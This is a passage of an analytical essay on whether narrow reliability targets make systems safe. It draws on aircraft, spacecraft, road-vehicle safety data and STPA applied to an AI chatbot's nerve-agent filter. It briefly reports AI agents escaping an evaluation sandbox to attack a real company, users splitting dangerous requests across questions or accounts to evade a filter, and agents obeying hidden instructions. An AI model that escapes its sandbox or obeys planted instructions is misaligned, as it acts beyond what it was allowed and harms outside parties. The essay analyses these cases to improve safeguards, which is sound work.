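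In tests, the false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one of less than 10 never does. Between those lengths, the result depends on timing, and a signal of 16 milliseconds has a 60% chance of covering two readings. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times the signals would have stopped the engines too early. The backup sensors made an early shutdown more likely. If each of the three legs independently had a 50% chance of producing a long enough false signal, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87.5%.

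It is hard to say which part failed. Sensors of this type were known to produce such signals. The software appears to have met all four requirements that its specification listed for processing the readings. A fifth requirement, not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres (later changed to 40) above the surface, appeared only in the document for the whole lander. Whoever copied the requirements into the software specification left it out. The software therefore did not meet the lander's requirements, and the board itself writes of "software errors". One added line of code, which resets the stored value, fixed the problem for the next lander.

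A narrow target for this software would probably have measured how often it stopped the engines promptly after a real touchdown, and the software might have scored 100%. The engineers tested it with a sensor stuck on, which it correctly ignored, but never with a brief false signal. They once unfolded the legs with the real software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly and didn't repeat the test after correcting the wiring. Before the landing, a team of experts listed this failure as possible, but the builder's description of the software satisfied them.

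JPL concluded that an ordinary test of the software alone would have caught the problem if the specification had required protection against such signals. The accident is therefore poor evidence against narrow tests, because the engineers had the right kind of test and were missing only the requirement to check.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, certainly had one faulty part. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, hadn't been calibrated properly (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, Los Angeles Times, 2019). A program called MCAS relied on this one sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle appeared too steep. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) explains that the 737 MAX's larger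 engines would have made it unstable in some rare conditions, and that Boeing used MCAS to avoid applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

MCAS responded to the false reading as its designers intended it to respond to a true one. The first three safety issues listed in the aircraft's review by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its ability to reset and repeat its command, and how far it could move the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement.

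Boeing rated an unintended movement of this kind as "Major", a category that didn't oblige it to analyse the failure more rigorously. Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash* reports that the company assumed pilots would know what to do if the nose dipped without a command, although the flight manual didn't mention MCAS. If a manufacturer expects pilots to recover from 999 malfunctions in 1,000, and they recover from only half, a malfunction is 500 times as likely to lead to a crash as the manufacturer expected. The failure rate it allows is then 500 times too high, so an aircraft can meet the target and still be dangerous.

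Boeing also argued to regulators that the function's successful record in the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). The function differed in important ways on the 737 MAX, and nobody explained these differences to the pilots. Byrnes's objection to relying on results from other conditions applies almost word for word.

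A narrow target for the angle-of-attack sensor would have measured how often its reading was correct. Suppose the reading is badly wrong on one flight in 100,000 and the fleet makes a million flights a year. With the same sensor reliability, pilots have to deal with ten wrong numbers a year if the reading only appears on a display, but if MCAS acts on the reading, it pushes the nose down for no reason on ten flights a year.

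A more reliable sensor would still have helped. The investigators named nine contributing factors, which Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) describes as conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. By that definition, engineers could also have reduced the risk by comparing two sensors or by limiting more tightly what MCAS could do, and neither change would have made any one part more reliable.

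### Whether such accidents are inevitable

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects many others, so operators have no time to step in. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build systems with both properties if an accident would be catastrophic.

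Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that the two properties raise the risk but find Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that had been added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate the parts, or add an interlock that prevents a dangerous combination of actions. Such measures often make a system simpler. Engineers can also protect people without foreseeing every cause of an accident, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships.

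Dulac and colleagues give air traffic control as an example of deliberate loose coupling. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with strict handover rules, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before two of them meet. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are safe largely because they aren't tightly coupled, whereas another school of researchers had cited both as proof that well-run organisations can operate tightly coupled systems safely. The Space Shuttle was tightly coupled, and NASA flew it with waivers for unresolved problems on more than 3,000 of its roughly 4,000 critical components.

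The company could loosen the coupling in its own service. If an account has asked several questions close to a dangerous subject, the chatbot could hold back the next answer until a person has read the questions together. Some chemistry students would have to wait, but the company wouldn't need to predict every way of splitting a request.

### The same argument about AI

Kroll and colleagues apply Leveson's argument to current AI systems. They treat benchmark results, including those for safety and alignment, as properties of a component, and argue that good results are necessary but can't establish that the whole system is safe. They criticize filters and red teaming on similar grounds, and say that many such methods confuse safety with better functioning.

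American hospitals used a model to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. If the developers had set a target of 99.99% for predicting costs and met it, the model would have been just as unfair.

Kroll and colleagues want organisations to track who is responsible for each requirement, act on bad news, and give internal critics real influence over decisions, rather than add more metrics. Someone who had traced every requirement for Mars Polar Lander from one document to the next would have noticed the missing sentence. But they don't estimate how much harm a filter prevents, and they don't dismiss technical work. They make a good case that a reliable filter is not enough, which Gooen had already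 granted.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a maintenance assistant that leads a technician to follow a procedure that has been replaced. Suppose the assistant's developers measure how often the search finds a procedure for the right machine, how often the language model reports it accurately, and how often the technician carries it out as described. All three rates could be 99.99%, and this case would count as a success in each, because none of them measures whether the procedure is still in force. Guo (2026) claims to prove in *The Deterministic Horizon* that diagnosing a retrieval pipeline takes at least as many independent metrics as the pipeline has stages. The developers in this example have one metric for every stage and still miss the error.

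The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation is a less clear case. The hazard was that agents with hacking skills could reach computers outside the test. If each agent's score recorded only whether it solved its task, the score wouldn't cover this hazard, because an agent could solve its task by attacking a real company.

The sandbox did fail, however, since the agents got out of it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* finds failures at four levels in such escapes: an agent discovers a way out, continues past the intended boundary, affects real systems without permission, and exposes weak oversight of the test. A better sandbox could have stopped the sequence at the start. OpenAI could set a narrow target for sandboxes, but it would have to derive that target from the hazard because it could not find it in the task scores.

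### Leveson's method, applied to the filter

Leveson's own method for finding hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), leads to requirements of this kind. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry out the method's four steps, which the company could apply to its chatbot.

The company first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The main loss is that somebody is poisoned with a nerve agent made with the chatbot's help. An analyst who starts from this loss would define the hazard as a person having received answers that together amount to usable instructions (H-1). This is broader than the company's earlier definition, a single request that the chatbot can answer, and it includes the dozen chemistry questions. A second hazard is that people can't get answers to harmless questions (H-2).

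Next, the company draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Its safety staff approve each version of the filter and read the log of blocked messages. The filter blocks messages or lets them through, and the service suspends accounts. The drawing shows two gaps. The filter receives each message without the user's earlier ones, and the staff learn nothing about dangerous messages that get through.

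In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Each finding names the controller, the command and the situation that makes the command dangerous, followed by the number of the hazard. In an example from *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a computer gives the command to shift into park while the vehicle is moving. The analyst then turns each finding into a constraint.

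| Unsafe control action | Constraint | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The filter doesn't block a message that asks for the instructions (H-1) | It must block such messages | Block rate on the 29,956 test messages |
| The filter doesn't block a question whose answer would complete the instructions (H-1) | It must judge each question together with the account's earlier ones | Block rate on split requests that chemists write |
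| The filter blocks a harmless question (H-2) | It must let harmless questions through | False refusal rate |
| The filter blocks a message after the chatbot has begun to answer (H-1) | It must decide before the user sees any text | Measure the delay |
| The service passes messages on while the filter is down (H-1) | It must stop the chatbot | Switch off the filter and send messages |
| The service lifts a suspension before anyone has reviewed the account (H-1) | It must keep the account closed until then | Try to use a suspended account |
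| The staff release a new filter before its tests are finished (H-1) | They must wait for the results | Inspect the release records |

In the last step, the analyst asks how each unsafe action could happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the command to disable Mars Polar Lander's thrusters back to a wrong process model, then to a false touchdown signal, and finally to the vibration of the legs. In the chatbot case, even after the company lets the filter read an account's earlier messages, the filter could still miss the twelfth chemistry question if the user asked the first eleven from other accounts. The company would then need a further constraint, such as an identity check for each new account.

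### Where the targets come from, and what is left over

Most of the constraints in the table are narrow targets. Three call for a success rate of the kind Gooen proposed, and engineers can test others with a stopwatch or a switch. Engineers have also automated part of the work. Abdulkhaleq's dissertation describes a way to translate unsafe scenarios from STPA into formal specifications and generate test cases from them. Leveson's method therefore gives testers more to do, but its advantage is that they start from the harm when they list tests. A company that starts from an available benchmark may never write the table's second row.

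Some of Leveson's supporters overstate her claim. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Sherwood (2018) defended his statement that MIT and others had debunked the idea that system safety is correlated with component reliability. Peter Ladkin had called this "somewhat misleading", and Winter (2018), in the same discussion, questioned such a general statement. A cause can matter a great deal without being necessary or sufficient. Smoking greatly increases the risk of lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Reliable parts can likewise make a system much safer without guaranteeing that it is safe.

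How much a reliability target improves safety depends on how many accidents it covers. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 serious attempts each year use split questions and the filter misses all of them. If one success in ten leads to a poisoning, these attempts cause five poisonings a year, 500 times what the regulator tolerates. The other 950 attempts cause about 0.01. Raising the filter's reliability from 99.99% to 99.999% would prevent less than 0.01 poisonings a year, while a crude check that caught half of the attempts using split questions would prevent 2.5.

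STPA can't guarantee a complete list of constraints. Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system but can prevent whole classes of accidents. The company's analysts may not think of a user who takes half the answers from another company's chatbot, and even if they do, they can't write a constraint that their own service could enforce. The table also doesn't limit how often each constraint may fail, so the company still has to divide the tolerated harm among them.

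The constraint on the staff is the hardest to test. Release records can show that the staff waited for the results in the past, but waiting may not have hurt the company then. Kroll and colleagues observe that a junior employee's objection prevails only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. The company won't know whether it has made that decision until a filter fails its tests the week before a launch.

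## What narrow safety features did for road vehicles

Crash records can settle part of the disagreement between Gooen and Byrnes. Engineers test a narrow safety feature on a track, and researchers later compare crashes in cars with and without it. The United States is a good place to make this comparison because its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975.

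### Antilock brakes on the track and on the road

Braking hard can lock a car's wheels, so that the tyres slide. If the front wheels lock, the car keeps going straight even if the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Antilock brakes sense when a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second.

Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles that had antilock brakes on all four wheels. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes the results. No vehicle turned sideways in 494 emergency stops in a straight line, but with the system switched off, vehicles turned sideways in 240 of 493 stops. If each stop counts as an independent test, the zero-failure formula supports a claim that the brakes keep a vehicle from turning sideways in at least 99.4% of such stops. The system also shortened stopping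 distances on wet asphalt and concrete by about 14%, though it lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels pile up stones that slow the car.

The first crash studies did not match these tests. NHTSA compared fatal crashes of cars from the last two model years without antilock brakes and the first two with them. Nobody knew exactly how far people had driven each group of cars, so the researchers used collisions with other vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes hardly affect, as a yardstick. The older cars had 431 fatal crashes in which they ran off the road and 1,021 yardstick crashes. The newer cars had 463 and 858:

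(463 / 858) / (431 / 1,021) = 0.540 / 0.422 = 1.28

Compared with the baseline, fatal run-off-road crashes had risen by 28%. A separate study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found the same increase.

Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with crashes from 1995 to 2007. The table shows their results for passenger cars.

| Type of fatal crash | Change with antilock brakes | 90% interval |
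|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | 9% more | 3% to 15% more |
| Running off a wet, snowy or icy road | 34% more | 20% to 50% more |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 13% fewer | 5% to 20% fewer |
| Causing a collision with another vehicle on a wet, snowy or icy road | 12% fewer | 3% to 20% fewer |
| All fatal crashes | 1% fewer | 2% more to 4% fewer |

The gains and losses almost cancel, so antilock brakes did not save lives overall as the track results might have led people to expect. They did reduce car crashes of all severities combined by 6%, and Kahane and Dang estimated that the savings in damage and minor injuries roughly cover the cost of about $380 a vehicle. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider requiring antilock brakes, and in 1996, after the first crash studies, the agency shelved the idea.

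One difference between the track and the road was the driver. NHTSA's test drivers were experts who knew to press the pedal firmly and keep it down. Many car owners had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, or took their foot off when the pedal began to vibrate. From 1995, regulators, manufacturers and insurers campaigned to teach drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes then fell from 28% to 9%, so the campaign and drivers' growing experience probably helped.

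Kahane and Dang could not explain the remaining 9%. One plausible explanation is that antilock brakes let a driver steer while braking, so a panicked swerve that would once have had no effect can now take the car off the road. NHTSA looked for such behaviour in a driving simulator and among volunteers on the road and found little evidence of it. An earlier study by Harless and Hoffer found the increase almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking, and only in the first few years.

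### Whether drivers take more risks

Drivers might also offset the benefit of a safety feature by driving faster or braking later. If a feature cuts the chance of a crash by 20% for the same style of driving, but people respond by driving in a way that raises their risk by 25%, the two effects cancel out, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

The best-known evidence for this is a 1980s trial with Munich taxis. Taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and their drivers drove less carefully. But taxi drivers spend all day in their cars, quickly learn what the brakes can do, and earn more if they finish a trip sooner. Private drivers rarely activate the system, so they have less chance to learn how much they can rely on it.

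NHTSA's research found little evidence that American drivers became more aggressive with antilock brakes. The crash figures don't fit a general increase in risk-taking very well either. If drivers had been following other cars more closely and taking corners faster, they should have hit more cars and pedestrians, but fatal collisions with pedestrians fell, as did collisions with other vehicles on wet roads. I think the Munich result shows that offsetting can happen, but the American data suggest it wasn't the main reason antilock brakes saved so few lives.

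### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control compares the direction the driver is steering with the way the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring it back on course, even if the driver hasn't touched the brakes.

The US standard for electronic stability control, FMVSS 126, has applied to all new light vehicles since September 2011. In its track test, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other, and the car has to stop rotating soon afterwards. The car also has to move far enough to the side, so a manufacturer can't pass by making it ignore the steering. The nerve agent filter needs a limit on false refusals for a similar reason.

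When it introduced the standard, NHTSA expected stability control to reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34% in cars and 59% in SUVs, and to save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation, which Kahane and Dang cite, found 36% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes for cars and 70% fewer for light trucks (including pickups, SUVs and vans). IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* estimates that stability control lowers the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half and the risk of a fatal multiple-vehicle crash by 20%.

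The latest NHTSA evaluation, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), covers crashes of all severities. It used 136 models that had gone from no stability control to having it as standard, without other safety or body changes at the same time. In police reports from 2013 to 2015, vehicles with stability control had a 47.7% lower risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover, after adjusting for vehicle type and speed. Webb also reports 51.6% lower odds of such a crash, but this seems to be a slip. The published coefficient of −0.6621 gives an odds ratio of 0.516, so the odds were 48.4% lower, which is closer to the main result.

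The figures show that stability control works. Webb did not evaluate the track test itself, so the figures don't show whether a car that barely passes the test protects people as well as one that passes easily.

Stability control had two advantages over antilock brakes. It addressed a major cause of death, since single-vehicle rollovers accounted for about a quarter of all passenger-vehicle occupant deaths between 1982 and 2021. It also required no new skill. According to Webb, drivers are often unaware that the system has intervened, so they have little reason to pump the brake pedal in alarm, and perhaps less reason to drive faster.

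Antilock brakes still contributed to this success. Stability control has to measure the speed of each wheel and brake it separately, and it uses the antilock system's parts to do so. Kahane and Dang combined the two effects on fatal crashes in which cars run off the road:

1 − (1 + 0.09) × (1 − 0.36) = 0.30

Antilock brakes alone made these crashes 9% more common, but adding stability control made them about 30% less common than with neither feature. The effect of antilock brakes alone on deaths therefore didn't show how useful they would be as part of a later system. Similarly, an AI safeguard could achieve little until a better one uses its outputs.

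The benefits also took a long time to spread. In 2014, two model years after stability control became standard on all new vehicles, IIHS reported that it was available on 47% of registered vehicles. IIHS didn't expect the share to reach 95% until 2032. By contrast, an AI company can install a new filter for all its users in a day.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect when the car is about to hit something, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't braked or has braked too gently. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit a low-speed version to nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022, and about 90% of those built in 2022 had some version. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* made the feature compulsory. It cites IIHS estimates that cars with the feature have 50% fewer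 crashes into the vehicle ahead, and that systems that detect pedestrians reduce crashes with them by 25% to 27%.

Few rear-end crashes kill anyone, so halving their number is less impressive next to what stability control achieved than it sounds. According to the rule, light vehicles were involved in nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, which caused 574,000 injuries and 1,798 deaths. The 6,272 pedestrians killed by cars that year made up 17% of all road deaths, which implies a total of about 36,900. Rear-end crashes therefore caused about 5% of road deaths. NHTSA notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, faster than the speeds the manufacturers' promise covered.

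Darkness is the main difficulty in protecting pedestrians, because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. A system that prevented half of the deaths in daylight and none in the dark would prevent only about 12% of the total. It would still look impressive in a daylight test, which would give little evidence of how well it works in the dark.

NHTSA wrote the new standard, FMVSS 127, to close both gaps. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its requirements:

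| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Approaching a vehicle ahead | Avoid contact at speeds up to 62 mph |
| Imminent collision with a vehicle | Brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph |
| Imminent collision with a pedestrian | Brake automatically at speeds up to 45 mph |
| Lighting | Detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness |

When NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking rule in 2024, it expected the standard to save at least 362 lives a year. It considered the technology ready because many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the test vehicle and the pedestrian dummy, even at higher speeds than its existing tests required. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records that NHTSA fixed an error in the test scenario where something hides the pedestrian from the car.

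Two years later, NHTSA was less confident. Its press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that systems in 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The headline is premature, because NHTSA has only proposed the extension, which would give major manufacturers until September 2031 instead of September 2029.

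The two assessments are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a system that often succeeds from one that almost always does. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in 95% of runs. Engineers who watch a few runs will be impressed, but the car has only a 36% chance of passing a test that requires 20 successes in 20 runs. A good demonstration in 2020 was therefore weak evidence that manufacturers could meet a strict standard by 2029.

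The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and finds it confusing that the government is also speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The manufacturers object to the standard itself, and their association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal court to review it in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month. The association's president said the rule would frustrate drivers, make cars more expensive and do little for safety.

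The frustration he complains about comes partly from false alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, reports that guardrails on curves and the shadows of overpasses have triggered some drivers' brakes. In 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle. Some of those trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane. A car passes so many harmless objects that even a very low error rate matters. If a system assesses 1,000 of them a day and wrongly brakes for one in a million, its driver will experience a false stop about once every three years. In its proposal, NHTSA asks for data on such stops and on the danger of unexpected braking.

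### Driverless cars

A driverless car combines many of these functions and has no driver to correct their mistakes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published peer-reviewed comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These comparisons are better evidence than a track test because their data come from public roads. They are weaker evidence about deaths, which are so rare that Kalra and Paddock's test needs hundreds of millions of miles.

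Cars can also behave dangerously in ways that a crash rate doesn't measure. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. A car that passes a bus without hitting a child doesn't add to the crash rate, but parents and regulators would reasonably want it to stop. Because the cars shared software, they all had the fault, but Waymo could also fix the whole fleet with a software update once somebody had noticed the problem.

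In the same month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo's cars blocked streets. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the power cut led to more requests than the staff could answer quickly. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once a day and the staff can handle 100 requests an hour. On an ordinary day they receive about 42 an hour, but if all the cars ask at once, the last one waits ten hours. Nobody could have predicted this delay from the average number of requests, because a power cut affects every car in the area at the same time.

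Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, has said that each additional nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. On this view, a team that took two years to go from 90% to 99% should expect to take another two to reach 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues expect much the same for AI agents, but the cloud engineer who commented on Byrnes's post was less hopeful.

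Driverless taxis show that persistent work can make cars reliable enough to drive themselves on city streets. We know little about how much work each additional nine of reliability took, because companies don't publish this. Some of the reliability comes from restricting where the cars drive and having people available to help.

### When a narrow feature saves lives

A feature's effect on total deaths depends on how many deaths come from the kind of crash it addresses. If s is the share of deaths from one type of crash, and c is the proportion by which the feature reduces them,

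overall reduction = Σ s × c

The sum includes every type of crash the feature affects, and c is negative for a type that becomes more common. For antilock brakes, the sum is close to zero. The table gives a rough calculation for the crashes that the other features mainly address.

| Feature and type of crash | Share of deaths | Measured reduction in crashes | Rough reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
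| Stability control, single-vehicle rollovers | 25% | 48% | 12% |
| Emergency braking, rear-end crashes | 5% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Emergency braking, pedestrians hit by the front of a light vehicle | 11% | 25% to 27% | about 3% |

These figures assume that a feature prevents the same share of fatal crashes as of other crashes, which is probably not true of emergency braking. The rollover figure is a share of deaths inside passenger vehicles, while the other two are shares of all road deaths. Even so, the comparison explains why two features that each halve one type of crash can save very different numbers of lives. A modest improvement in emergency braking at night could save more people than a near-perfect system for slow traffic.

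The record supports Gooen's view that narrow engineering can be a big part of making a complex system safer. Engineers didn't need a theory of traffic, or of why people drive too fast, to develop stability control. But antilock brakes support Byrnes's warning about test conditions. The tests left out ordinary drivers in a panic, and more stops by expert drivers could not have revealed the omission.

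In both cases, regulators could check the track results against crash data. NHTSA evaluated stability control in 2004, 2007 and 2011 as more data became available, and Webb's evaluation came after the standard had been in force for 14 years. Using 13 years of crashes and adjusting for airbags, Kahane and Dang found that part of the increase in run-off-road crashes remained. Several studies from around 2000 had suggested that the increase had disappeared, but they used only two or three years of data. They also attributed some lives saved by airbags to antilock brakes, because many models received both at about the same time.

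### Where the comparison with AI fails

Stability control that works well on ice this winter should still work next winter, because ice doesn't change in response to it. A filter's good record from last year may be a poor guide to this year, since attackers look for its weaknesses. The comparison with cars works better for dangers without an adversary, such as an assistant giving a technician an outdated procedure.

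Cars also change slowly enough to study. Webb could compare the same car model before and after it received stability control, and Kahane and Dang could follow the brakes for most of the cars' service lives. AI companies often replace a model within months. A shadow deployment like Anthropic's quickly gives them data on false refusals, but not on the harmful messages that a filter misses.

Outsiders can count car crashes from police reports, which recorded about 6.3 million in the United States in 2015, and independent researchers at IIHS could confirm NHTSA's surprising result on antilock brakes. AI companies hold most records of their filters' failures, and many failures leave no record that anyone can identify. If a company claimed that its filter had halved the number of dangerous answers, an independent researcher would usually have no similar public database to check the claim against.

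The worst harms from AI may be too rare for this kind of learning. NHTSA's first study of antilock brakes in cars found the 28% increase by comparing 431 crashes with 463. With a tenth as many crashes of every kind, chance alone would have produced a difference that large about one time in three, which is too often to support a firm conclusion. The nerve agent filter is meant to limit poisonings to one a century. Even if it were ten times worse than the company believed, the company would wait ten years on average for the first poisoning.

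Waiting for such data is unacceptable anyway when a catastrophe would be irreversible. People died because of the flaw in antilock brakes, but society survived and had time to educate drivers and add stability control. AI developers can learn this way from frequent, limited failures, such as agents that obey a hidden instruction and email the wrong person. If developers published how often these failures happened before and after each new safeguard, other researchers could find out whether the safeguard had worked, or whether users had responded by letting their agents do riskier things unsupervised.
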